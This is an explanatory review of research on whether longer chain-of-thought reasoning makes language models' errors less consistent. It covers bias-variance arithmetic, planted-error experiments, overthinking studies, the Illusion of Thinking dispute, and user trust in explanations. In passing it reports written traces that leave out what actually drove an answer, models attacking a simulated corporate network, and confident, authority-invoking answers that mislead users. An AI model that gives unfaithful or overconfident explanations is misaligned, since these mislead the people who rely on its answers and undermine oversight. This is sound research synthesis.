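Here $\alpha$ measures how well the step addresses the remaining error, $\gamma$ is how strongly the model responds to what it finds, and $\varepsilon_k$ is random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. A useful step removes part of the old error but adds a little noise. If $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ stay the same throughout, and $\rho = 1-\gamma\alpha$, the expected squared error after $N$ steps is

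$$\underbrace{b_0\,\rho^{2N}}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\sigma^2\gamma^2\,\frac{1-\rho^{2N}}{1-\rho^2}}_{\text{variance}}$$

where $b_0$ is the squared error at the start, which is the same in every run. Jin and colleagues conclude that more steps first reduce the total error and then increase it, so there is a best length for a trace. That doesn't follow from this formula. The variance doesn't grow without limit, as their proof assumes, but levels off at $\sigma^2\gamma^2/(1-\rho^2)$. If the starting error is above that level, the total error falls towards it and never rises again.

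Another consequence of the formula bears directly on the dispute about error-incoherence. The table shows what happens if the starting error is 1, each step removes 10% of the remaining distance, and the noise levels off at 0.1.

| Steps | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.349 | 0.065 | 0.414 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.122 | 0.088 | 0.209 | 0.42 |
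| 20 | 0.015 | 0.099 | 0.113 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 0.000 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 1.00 |

In this example, longer reasoning causes higher error-incoherence, but each added step also improves the answer on average. So proving that longer reasoning causes error-incoherence wouldn't show that models should reason less.

The error can rise again only if something changes partway through the reasoning. Suppose that after the 20th step the model keeps revising its answer without improving it, so $\alpha$ drops to zero but the noise continues. Each further step then adds 0.019 to the variance, and ten more steps bring the total error from 0.113 back up to 0.303.

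Jin and colleagues' experiments are consistent with that picture but don't test it closely. The researchers asked models to work out hidden rules from records of chess, poker, dice and blackjack games. Limiting the output to 1,000 tokens moderately improved accuracy, but they didn't measure whether the limit also made the errors more alike.

### How much a model corrects

Whether errors accumulate depends on how many the model catches or ignores. To measure this, Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took reasoning traces that led to right answers, changed one step to a wrong one, deleted everything after it and had the model continue from there.

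When errors were planted in its reasoning, the small chat model Gemma-2-9B went on to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on grade-school arithmetic, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The errors planted in the grade-school problems were of a different kind from the others, but difficulty still mattered when the kind of error was the same. Numerical errors led to wrong answers about 16 times as often in the multistep arithmetic of BIG-Bench Hard as in the grade-school problems. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model with reasoning training, carried fewer of the planted errors through to its answers.

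Suppose a reasoning trace has 100 steps, each with a 1% chance of introducing a mistake. If every mistake survived, 63% of traces would end in a wrong answer. At the survival rates that Jia and Mu measured for planted mistakes in Gemma, about 4%, 20% and 34% would. This rough calculation treats the steps as independent, and a planted mistake may be easier to notice than one the model makes itself, so the real figures could be higher.

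These results also make it harder to separate the effects of difficulty and length. Hard tasks seem to weaken a model's ability to recover from mistakes, and they also lead to longer traces, which give it more chances to make them. Errors could then accumulate as Hägele and colleagues describe, but mainly on hard questions, while a long trace on an easy question might do little harm.

The simplest correction from outside is to average several runs, which researchers call ensembling. Hägele and colleagues ran o4-mini 320 times on every GPQA question and averaged the probabilities it gave to the options, in groups of up to 32 runs. With ten groups of each size, they could measure how much the averages still differed from one another. If one run has squared bias $B$ and variance $V$, the average of $E$ independent runs has

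$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{V/E}{B + V/E}$$

If bias and variance start out equal, error-incoherence falls from 0.5 with one run to 0.2 with four and 0.03 with 32. As expected, the measured variance fell in proportion to $1/E$, where $E$ is the number of runs, while the bias stayed the same.

That result follows mostly from arithmetic and doesn't explain why the runs differed, but it shows that the variation is easy to remove when a user can repeat the question. Repetition is less practical for an agent that acts in the world, because it can't average 32 attempts at an action such as deleting a file. A check before each irreversible action might provide some of the same benefit, but the researchers didn't test one.

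### Successes on very long tasks

In 2026, models succeeded at some remarkable, very long tasks, which they should have failed if errors always accumulated. One commenter under *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* called the "Hot Mess" paper's premise ridiculous because AI companies are working so hard to keep models coherent for longer. A co-author of the paper replied that the companies are reducing the overall error rate, while the paper is about what the remaining errors look like. A success is therefore evidence about how often a model fails, and only indirectly about whether its failures are consistent.

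In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. If all of them worked the whole time, that is about 100 years of work for a single agent. A computer has checked the proof.

The check matters because a search with a reliable checker needs only one success. If each of 10,000 independent attempts had a 1-in-10,000 chance of producing a valid proof, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 63%. The other attempts wouldn't affect the result, however differently they failed. Variation between attempts helps, since 10,000 identical attempts would be no better than one. The agents probably shared results, so their attempts weren't independent, but the same reasoning applies to each intermediate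 result that a computer can check.

The Navier–Stokes proof shows that random errors don't have to accumulate when something outside the model can reject them. A single agent working for 88 hours without a checker might still have accumulated them.

The UK AI Security Institute's report *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) is stronger evidence of consistency. Both OpenAI models successfully attacked the institute's hardest simulated company network, without help, in every completed run. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. If we count only whether the attack worked, none of the three models' results varied between completed runs. By that measure, GPT-5.6 Sol's error was all bias, and the two newer models had no error.

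The models got feedback from the network itself in these attacks, so nobody had to grade each step. An agent can see whether a stolen password opens an account, and it can try another command when one fails. Failed attempts also carried little risk because there were no active defenders to notice them. A setup error gave the models extra access at the start. How much can be inferred about reliability from the record depends on the number of runs. Ten successes out of ten, for example, would be compatible with a true success rate of about 74%.

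Both tasks were therefore long but gave the models a way to detect errors. Long arguments about history or law, and forecasts whose outcomes are years away, may offer no similar check. The successes show that AI can do long work without becoming incoherent, but they provide little evidence about long reasoning that nothing checks.

### Evidence from 2026 models

The comparison of shorter and longer runs still relies on models from 2025. The closest equivalent with current models, *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026), tested seven, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. It measured whether a model's probabilities agree with one another, which is a different kind of coherence.

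In one of his questions, several sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and one of them may be careful or careless. The correct probabilities are 25.8% that this source is careful, 11.4% that the plant closes if it is, and 37.4% that the plant closes if it isn't. Together they imply

$$0.258 \times 0.114 + 0.742 \times 0.374 \approx 0.307$$

so a model that gives those three figures should also give a probability of about 31% when someone asks directly whether the plant will close. Potash asked for each figure in a separate conversation and measured how far the direct answer was from the one the other figures implied.

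The two most coherent models used the fewest reasoning tokens, 400 to 500 per answer. Three less coherent models used between 4,400 and 7,200. But these models differ in many ways besides reasoning length, so Potash also asked each model some questions in three different wordings. Answers to the wordings that led to longer reasoning were neither more nor less coherent. The correlation between length and incoherence ranged from −0.08 to 0.13, and the margin of error included zero for every model.

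This is evidence against longer reasoning making models less coherent in every sense. It doesn't contradict Hägele and colleagues, because a model's probabilities could agree with each other even if its answers varied between runs. The test was fairly small, with 83 comparisons, each worded three ways, so it could have missed a modest effect.

Potash's results also show why repeating a question helps some models more than others. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, were equally incoherent on average. GLM's inconsistencies changed mostly with the wording, so averaging its answers across wordings would remove many of them. Many of Gemini's inconsistencies persisted in all three wordings.

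The title of *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) seems to contradict the Hot Mess result. If reasoning concentrates errors, wrong runs should give the same answer more often, and a user who takes the most common answer won't notice the mistake. Both claims could still be true if reasoning training makes a model's errors more alike overall while its longest runs remain less consistent than its shortest.

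In the same paper, longer outputs on a set of mathematics problems predicted wrong answers about equally well in models with and without reasoning training, with average AUROCs of 0.872 and 0.878 respectively. This suggests that the link between length and error is not specific to reasoning models. In all eight models, length was a weaker signal on other kinds of questions.

### An experiment that could settle the question

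To find out whether longer reasoning causes inconsistent answers, a researcher has to let the model start reasoning and then choose the length of each run at random. This would require an open-weight model, because the researcher needs to save the partial trace and resume from it.

The model would begin a question, and the researcher would save its trace after, say, 2,000 tokens. Many runs would then continue from that same point. A random draw would decide whether each one had to answer immediately, after another 2,000 tokens or after another 8,000. The researcher would repeat this from many different starts on each question. If $f$ is the final answer and $s$ the saved start, the variance at each length splits into two parts:

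$$\text{variance} = \underbrace{E\big[\mathrm{Var}(f\mid s)\big]}_{\text{arises after the start}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\big(E[f\mid s]\big)}_{\text{depends on the start}}$$

If long reasoning makes answers less consistent, answers that share a start should vary more as the assigned reasoning length grows. If confused starts cause the inconsistency, answers should differ mainly between starts, and adding tokens should make little difference. Some questions may instead allow more answers when the reasoning is longer. Running several models on the same questions would help test this, since those questions should produce scattered answers in all of the models.

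The experiment would also need to vary what the model writes in the extra tokens. The model could check earlier steps in some runs, try a new approach in others, and restate what it had already written in a third set. Otherwise, an experimenter who forces a model to continue might mistake the effect of pointless repetition for the effect of length. The experimenter should also report bias, variance and total error separately, because error-incoherence can rise even as a model's answers improve.

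## What goes wrong inside a long chain of reasoning

Comparing final answers reveals that a model's runs disagree, but not what happened in any one of them. To find that out, researchers read the traces, or cut them at some point and have the model continue from there. A small puzzle can illustrate the failures they describe. Ann, Ben, Cal and Dee ran a race. Ann beat Ben, Cal finished directly behind Ann, and Dee came last. Ben wore the number 2. Who came second? (The answer is Cal.)

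A trace contains a contradiction if one step has Ann beating Ben, a later step relies on an order with Ben ahead, and the model withdraws neither. It contains an abandoned line of thought if the model tries putting Ben second, finds no place for Cal and drops the idea. The model has been distracted by an irrelevant detail if it tries to work out what Ben's number has to do with second place. It has reopened a settled answer if it establishes that Cal came second, then writes "Wait" and goes through the same clues again.

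Going back is often useful. Dropping the idea that Ben came second rules out a possibility, and later steps can build on that. In drift, by contrast, the trace moves away from the question or goes over it again without ruling anything out. The wording doesn't separate the two, since both may begin with "Wait". A better test is to cut the trace before and after a stretch of reasoning, let the model finish many times from each point, and compare how often it is right:

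$$\text{value of a stretch} = P(\text{right}\mid\text{trace to its end}) - P(\text{right}\mid\text{trace to its start})$$

A positive value means the stretch of reasoning helped, a value near zero means it made no difference, and a negative value means the model would have done better without it.

### Distraction by irrelevant detail

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which more reasoning makes models less accurate. In the simplest task, they told the model that you have an apple and an orange, added one to five irrelevant snippets of probability or computer code, and asked how many fruits you have (always 2).

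The researchers varied the amount of reasoning in two ways. In the "controlled" version, they asked for more or less reasoning with phrases ranging from "don't think" to "ultrathink", plus a token budget or effort level. In the "natural" version, they let each model answer every question five times and ranked the answers by length.

With controlled budgets, Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time without reasoning, but with long reasoning its accuracy fell to 85–90% with mathematical snippets and to about 80% with code snippets. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 stayed fairly stable with mathematical snippets and improved with code snippets. Without a controlled budget, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy with five mathematical snippets fell from 70% in its shortest runs to 30% in its longest, but there was no such drop with controlled budgets. In the traces that went wrong, the models often considered the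 simple answer and then returned to the snippets.

The result for Claude Opus 4 is good evidence that the extra reasoning did harm, because the questions were the same at every budget. But telling a model to think harder may also suggest that the question is harder than it looks. Such hints affected answers in another version of the task, where the questions mentioned the odds that two people in a room share a birthday and then asked how many rooms there were. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 did worse on these questions as they reasoned more. In their traces, they named the birthday paradox and applied its solution. Adding irrelevant snippets to these questions tended to raise accuracy, most of all for o3, apparently because the snippets hid the resemblance to the paradox.

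Drift can also be gradual. In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Study time had a correlation of 0.73 with the real grades. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned more, its predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress, which were much weaker predictors. Putting 8 or 16 solved examples in the prompt largely prevented this.

On logic-grid puzzles, which ask who lives where or does what, Claude Opus 4, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 were all less accurate in their longer runs when they chose how long to reason. In their shortest runs, the models worked through the clues systematically, while in the longest they tried every arrangement and second-guessed sound deductions. The pattern was much less regular when the reasoning budget was controlled. Claude Opus 4's accuracy rose, fell and rose again as its reasoning got longer, and most of o3's changes were within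 the margin of error. Runs that are going badly tend to become long, so the uncontrolled runs make length look more harmful than it is.

Gema and colleagues built these tasks to expose failures. On standard arithmetic tests, the same kinds of models stayed accurate however long they reasoned.

### Failed attempts

A similar pattern appears among answers to the same ordinary hard question. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) had four open models answer each of 90 competition mathematics problems 20 times. They then scored the models in three ways, counting only the shortest answer to each problem, only the longest, or one chosen at random.

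| Model | Shortest | Random | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Super 49B | 63.4% | 47.7% | 28.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 60.0% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% | 68.9% | 56.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 83.3% | 78.2% | 58.9% |

In all four models, choosing the longest run instead of a random one lowered accuracy more than choosing the shortest raised it. That fits the idea that a few runs go badly wrong and become very long. Nemotron used about 5,700 tokens on the easiest third of the problems and 16,600 on the hardest third, so the accuracy result doesn't mean that hard problems need little reasoning.

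The researchers also counted words such as "but", "wait" and "hmm" as signs of backtracking. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B averaged 95 of these words in right answers and 352 in wrong ones. Wrong answers were longer, which explains part of the difference, but right answers usually had fewer even among traces of similar length, except for DeepSeek-R1 on mathematics. The count includes both useful corrections and pointless doubts, so a high count isn't enough to show that the reasoning drifted.

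Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, measured failed attempts more directly. They collected 16 traces per question from ten models, on 300 mathematics problems and 198 science questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then drew each trace as a graph and marked the steps in branches that the trace had abandoned. The failed-step fraction is

$$\text{failed-step fraction} = \frac{\text{steps in abandoned branches}}{\text{all steps}}$$

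If four of a trace's 16 steps are in abandoned branches, its failed-step fraction is 0.25. An abandoned step doesn't necessarily contain an error, and a trace with no abandoned steps can still reach a wrong answer.

In comparisons of traces for the same question, most models did better with shorter traces and less review of earlier steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an exception on mathematics, where it did better with more review. A lower failed-step fraction went with higher accuracy in all ten models and on both sets of questions. Picking the run with the lowest fraction from a set of 64 runs raised accuracy on AIME 2025 by roughly 5–13% over picking one at random.

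To find out whether failed branches do harm or are just a symptom of a bad run, Feng and colleagues edited 240 traces that had ended in wrong answers. They made three versions of each trace, with a failed branch kept, removed or replaced with a short summary, and had the model continue eight times from each version. The table gives the share of continuations that reached the right answer.

| Model and branch | Kept | Summarized | Removed |
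|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first failed branch | 20.9% | 28.1% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last failed branch | 9.7% | 22.6% | 23.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b, first failed branch | 28.1% | 29.5% | 36.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b, last failed branch | 16.5% | 25.2% | 27.3% |

By the test above, these branches had values between −8 and −14 points. In three of the four rows, the summary gave more than 80% of the benefit of removing the branch. So most of the harm seems to come from having the full text of the failed attempt in view, and little from knowing that the idea failed.

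The experiment lacks an important control because none of the edits removed an equally long stretch of successful steps. That comparison would show how much of the gain is specific to failed branches. All 240 traces had ended badly, so removing almost any stretch might help by discarding part of what caused the failure.

### Reopening a settled answer

*Does Thinking More always Help?* describes an experiment that inserted "Wait" whenever a model tried to stop, forcing it to reopen its answer. On grade-school arithmetic, a model with 1.5 billion parameters was right 82.2% of the time after its usual 385 tokens and 87.3% after 1,100, but further reviews lowered its accuracy to 70.3% by about 16,000 tokens. Spending the same number of tokens on separate short runs and taking the most common answer raised accuracy by about 10 points instead.

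The paper uses entropy to measure the growing spread of answers, but this measure probably also counts different wordings of the same answer, so the real spread may have grown much less. On a harder set of problems, the entropy reached 3.0 while the model was still right 78.3% of the time. If entropy counted only different final answers, each problem would need more than a thousand equally likely wrong answers to produce those figures. The three models in the study were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

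Models also reopen settled answers even when not prompted to, usually with little effect. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut off the reasoning traces of three open models after every sentence and made the model answer immediately. The model's confidence usually jumped in a single sentence, after which the answer stayed the same. Gemma 4 reached this point after 13–23% of its trace and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%.

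Much of the text after that point reads like careful checking but had little effect on the answer. When the researchers altered 20% of the numbers in it, gpt-oss-20b gave the same final answer in 95% of runs, compared with 61% when they altered 20% of the numbers in the text before the jump. Before the jump, the model often did abandon one guess for another. On one set of mathematics problems, traces in which it did so at least once were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the answer. A phrase like "let me check" can therefore introduce useful backtracking early in a trace and mere repetition later. Scalena and colleagues kept only traces in which reasoning had greatly raised the probability of the right answer, so their results mostly describe successful runs.

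Some models use far more tokens on rechecking than others. The 2026 paper *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* gave models coding tasks with conflicting instructions of different priority. It reports that large Qwen models and Kimi K2.5 drafted code and then repeatedly rechecked every instruction, which added thousands of tokens without changing the answer. The median trace was about 7,000 tokens for Qwen 3.5-397B and 1,000 for GPT-5.4, which was the most accurate model on these tasks.

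### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

The best-known claim about failures inside long reasoning comes from Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested models on puzzles of adjustable size. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of $n$ disks takes at least $2^n-1$ moves.

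Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini solved small puzzles but almost none beyond a certain size, about eight disks for the Tower of Hanoi. Near that size they began to write shorter reasoning traces, although they were well below their token limits. Giving them the solution method in the prompt didn't help.

The researchers then checked every attempted solution in Claude's traces. On easy puzzles, Claude often found the right solution early, then went on to explore wrong ones. On medium puzzles, it found the right solution late, after many wrong attempts. On the hardest puzzles, it never found the right solution and often stayed with an early wrong attempt until the end.

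Lawsen (2025) argued in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, that the tests were at fault. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of people must cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet the models got a zero for failing to find one. The largest towers had solutions too long to write out. Fifteen disks take 32,767 moves, and at about ten tokens a move, the list alone is five times as long as a 64,000-token limit allows. When Lawsen asked instead for a program that prints the moves, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, although he ran only a few trials.

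Shojaee and colleagues then removed the impossible crossings and the towers of more than 12 disks, but the early failures remained. Solving an eight-disk tower takes 255 moves, or roughly 2,550 tokens, which is far below the limit. The first illegal move typically came at around move 40. In River Crossing, models mostly failed with three or more pairs, even though the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves. DeepSeek-R1 still failed with the temperature at zero, so random sampling wasn't the main cause.

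Claude's error rate per move must have risen with the size of the puzzle, so a constant rate of small slips doesn't explain the failures either. At one error every 40 moves, a model would correctly finish the 31 moves for five disks only about 46% of the time, but Claude solved that puzzle almost perfectly.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To rule out output length as the obstacle, they asked for only a few moves at a time, but the model still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi from about eight disks. Two copies taking turns did worse, and often moved the same disks back and forth, following the rules but getting no closer to the goal. In River Crossing, the model reliably got 100 pairs across when the boat held four people, but had trouble with four or five pairs when it held three.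 The number of moves was therefore a poor guide to difficulty.

Both sides were partly right. The original test included impossible puzzles and lists too long for the models to output, and the programs suggest that the models knew the method for the Tower of Hanoi. But they also made mistakes when carrying out that method step by step, well within their output limits. All these models date from the first half of 2025, so the sizes at which they failed are out of date.

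### Tests on models of 2026

Most results from more recent tests on other tasks don't support a general rule that more reasoning makes models worse. *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), which tests how well agents judge their own scientific experiments, preregistered its analysis of reasoning effort and ran it on 66 tasks. Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models improved steeply with more reasoning, but the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't. Qwen3.8 reasoned at length but still scored poorly.

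When more reasoning effort lowers scores, the drop is mostly small or has another possible cause. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) tests whether models can work out what words like "here" and "this" refer to. GPT-5.2's score rose from 0.156 without reasoning to 0.942 at its highest setting, while Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash each scored slightly lower at their highest setting than at the one below it. *CLASHarness* (2026) measured ten models on computer tasks at low and high effort. Claude Sonnet 5 gained 7.0 percentage points at high effort. Gemini 3.5 Flash lost 10.5, failing 63 tasks it had passed at low effort and passing no new ones. But the test stopped every attempt after 20 actions, and models took more actions at high effort, so Gemini 3.5 Flash may have run out of actions before finishing.

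There is little evidence on contradictions inside the reasoning traces of the strongest models. The closest study is *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026), which tested how well eight models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.8-Flash, find the best explanation for some evidence. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, split the written reasoning into steps and scored it on 13 features, including unresolved contradiction. Longer traces were less accurate within the same set of questions, and for two of the three models in the main comparison, long traces did worse than answering directly.

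Their method has two weaknesses as a measure of contradiction. The models wrote this reasoning because the prompt asked for it, so it may differ from the traces they produce by default. The method also uses a model to judge whether the reasoning contradicts itself, and Santano planted contradictions and found that a model judges them unreliably.

*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tests whether open-weight models recognize contradictions in chains of statements, but leaves larger frontier models and the analysis of traces to future work. Outside researchers can't easily do that work, because for some leading models they can see only a summary of the reasoning.

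Contradictions between answers are easier to find than contradictions within a trace. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on the same logic problems in two equivalent wordings. More reasoning effort let the model handle larger problems. At high effort, it got 94.0% of the largest problems right in the original wording and 65.0% in the other. It must often have given contradictory answers to the same problem, even if each trace was consistent.

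### What a tidy trace leaves out

A trace without contradictions is weak evidence that its answer is right. If, for example, 90% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones came with such a trace, seeing one would raise the chance that an answer is right from 50% to only 0.9/(0.9 + 0.7), or about 56%.

The trace may also leave out what drove the answer. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied how reasoning models decide whether to use a tool. They trained a simple classifier on a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. The classifier predicted the decision with high confidence, in some cases before the model had written any reasoning.

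Predicting a decision from an early signal doesn't show that the signal caused it, so the researchers changed the model's activations in the direction that the classifier had found. This reversed the model's behavior in 7–79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. The trace then often contained reasons for the new decision rather than objections to it. In those cases, a reader would have seen a plausible argument and no sign that someone had tampered with the model.

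The written reasoning may still have influenced the decision, because the tampering could have changed the text, which then changed the decision. The wide range also means the early signal was far from decisive in some settings. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reported some success in reading the final answer early in the one reasoning model it tested, but little success in changing that answer.

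Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, compared the written reasoning of nine models with internal signs that the model had committed to an answer. The two matched on only 61.9% of steps. In most of the mismatches, the written deliberation continued after the answer had settled. A contradiction in that part of the text may have no effect on the answer, so counting contradictions would overstate the damage they do.

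### How confident runs can disagree

Together, these findings suggest how high confidence and disagreement between runs might coexist, although none of the experiments tested this explanation. In each run, the model commits to a guess, partly by chance, and because of lock-in, the rest of the trace mostly supports it. Every trace looks consistent and ends with high confidence, but the guesses differ from run to run.

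Alternatively, every run might start from the same wrong guess. Suppose two models are each 40% accurate on four-option questions and always state 90% confidence. The first gets each question right in 40% of its runs and spreads its errors evenly over the other three options. The second gives the same answer to a question in every run, and that answer is right for 40% of the questions. If $\pi_k$ is the share of runs that choose option $k$, the chance that two runs agree is $\sum_k \pi_k^2$.

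| | Different guesses | Shared guess |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 40% | 40% |
| Stated confidence | 90% | 90% |
| Overconfidence gap | 50 points | 50 points |
| Chance that two runs agree | 28% | 100% |
| Error-incoherence | 0.6 | 0 |

Calibration error is the same for both models, and a single trace looks equally convincing in either case. Only repeated runs separate them.

There is some evidence that models commit to an answer early. In one of the *AbductionBench* tasks, models received evidence about a cyberattack over four to six turns and named a culprit after each. Salimi and colleagues found that the models rarely revised their first choice. But the models ran with their built-in reasoning off or at a minimum, so the result may not apply to long reasoning traces.

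Scalena and colleagues compared separate runs of gpt-oss-20b on the same mathematics problem and found that they shared many of the guesses the model had held and then discarded. The median overlap between these sets of guesses was 0.71, where 1 means identical sets. Runs that consider the same candidates may still settle on different ones.

The main problem with the account is that early commitment seems weakest on hard questions, where Hägele and colleagues found the least consistent errors. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports that on easy recall questions, the final answer was detectable inside the model almost from the start. On harder questions, it emerged gradually, along with the written reasoning. The account could still hold if late commitment has the same effect. The model might go through several guesses, settle on one near the end for a weak reason, and still report high confidence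 because the last part of the trace supports it.

A researcher could tell these cases apart by running an open-weight model many times on each question and having it give an answer and a confidence level at regular points in its reasoning. If the model commits to different guesses in different runs, the early answers should differ between runs and predict the final ones, and confidence should rise about as much in wrong runs as in right ones. If it commits to the same wrong guess each time, the early answers should already agree. If small errors accumulate instead, the runs should start with the same answer and diverge later.

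The researcher could then replace the guess in a trace with another option and let the model continue. If the final answer matches the inserted guess, the model is sticking to a guess because it is already in the text. If the model keeps returning to its original answer, the error comes from what it learned in training, and changing the start of the trace won't remove it.

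## What this means for users who cannot check the answer

Someone who asks a chatbot a hard question usually sees only one answer, in fluent prose and sometimes with a summary of the reasoning. They don't know whether the chatbot would answer differently if asked again. They seldom get a probability that the answer is correct, let alone one that anybody has tested.

Answers often sound better supported than they are. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analyzed 368,644 exchanges in which a user replied to a checkable answer. They detected language invoking research, experts or some other authority in 31.9% of the answers, but a web address in only 1.33%. In a small audit, about a third of the detected phrases did not invoke an authority, so the first figure may be nearer 21%. The collections may also be missing some links that users saw. Users questioned or disputed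 28.7% of the answers in their replies. Some of the other users may have checked elsewhere, which the records wouldn't show.

Models' hedging doesn't help users much either. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models seldom hedged and stated an average confidence of 94%, regardless of how good their explanations were. Biswas and Lin found uncertain wording in 62% of the answers from xAI's Grok, but such wording is informative only if it appears more often in wrong answers than in right ones, which they didn't measure.

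### How people read explanations

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) measured how well a model's answers convey its uncertainty to readers. The 301 participants each read a model's answers to 40 questions, with explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's token probabilities, which the participants couldn't see. The table gives the AUROC for each, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

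| Model and questions | Model's probabilities | People reading its usual explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The explanations conveyed little of the information in the models' probabilities. In a second experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. Participants trusted answers less when the explanation began with "I am not sure" and more when it was longer, but the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is A".

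Steyvers and colleagues then analyzed only the ratings of explanations whose wording matched the model's internal probability. In these ratings, people's confidence was better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve, because they rarely knew enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Such wording therefore mainly helps people who can decline to act or look for evidence elsewhere.

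None of those models wrote long reasoning traces. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested traces directly with five groups of 25 high-school graduates. Each person judged eight DeepSeek-R1 answers, half of them wrong, to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment.

| What the group saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgments |
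|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

People who saw the full trace accepted more right answers but no more wrong ones, so the figures from Palod and colleagues don't quite support their conclusion that traces persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Only the one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers. Each acceptance rate is based on only about 100 judgments, so chance could explain even the seven-point benefit of seeing both sides. Still, people who read the full trace accepted more than half of the wrong answers. When readers called a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, but their judgment was correct only 56% of the time.

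*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) describes a larger experiment that gives clearer evidence that displayed reasoning can mislead. In it, 752 people predicted hiring decisions from ratings of job candidates. In the second half, they also saw a personality-fit rating that the researchers said the AI didn't have. Participants made a decision, saw a recommendation from Gemini 2.5 Pro and then decided again. Their final decisions agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with extensive reasoning. The extra rating improved accuracy by 18.2 percentage points when they saw no reasoning, but only by 16.2 points with brief reasoning and 15.0 points with extensive reasoning.

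These effects are modest, but they occurred in people who had good reason to overrule the AI. Whether the AI showed reasoning seems to have mattered more than how long the reasoning was. The time a model takes may also affect trust. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), participants interpreted a chatbot's visible thinking time as effort, and those using an expert-style chatbot described trusting it more.

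Readers can catch some errors in the reasoning itself. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, asked 800 people whether a model's reasoning about a moral situation contained an error. Each person saw one example, either clean or with an error the researchers had planted. Participants flagged 69.0% of the contradictions and 66.3% of the invented details, but only 39.4% of the omissions. Omissions were also the most common error in model reasoning that the researchers had not altered. Participants flagged 15.5% of the clean examples as well. A confident tone cut the odds of flagging an error by about 39%, although it didn't make people agree with the model more.

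In an experiment with 308 people, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) similarly found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*). People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself or the answer came with links to sources. But a wrong answer with a tidy explanation may show no warning signs. The explanation may also leave out what determined the answer, as in the experiments on unfaithful traces.

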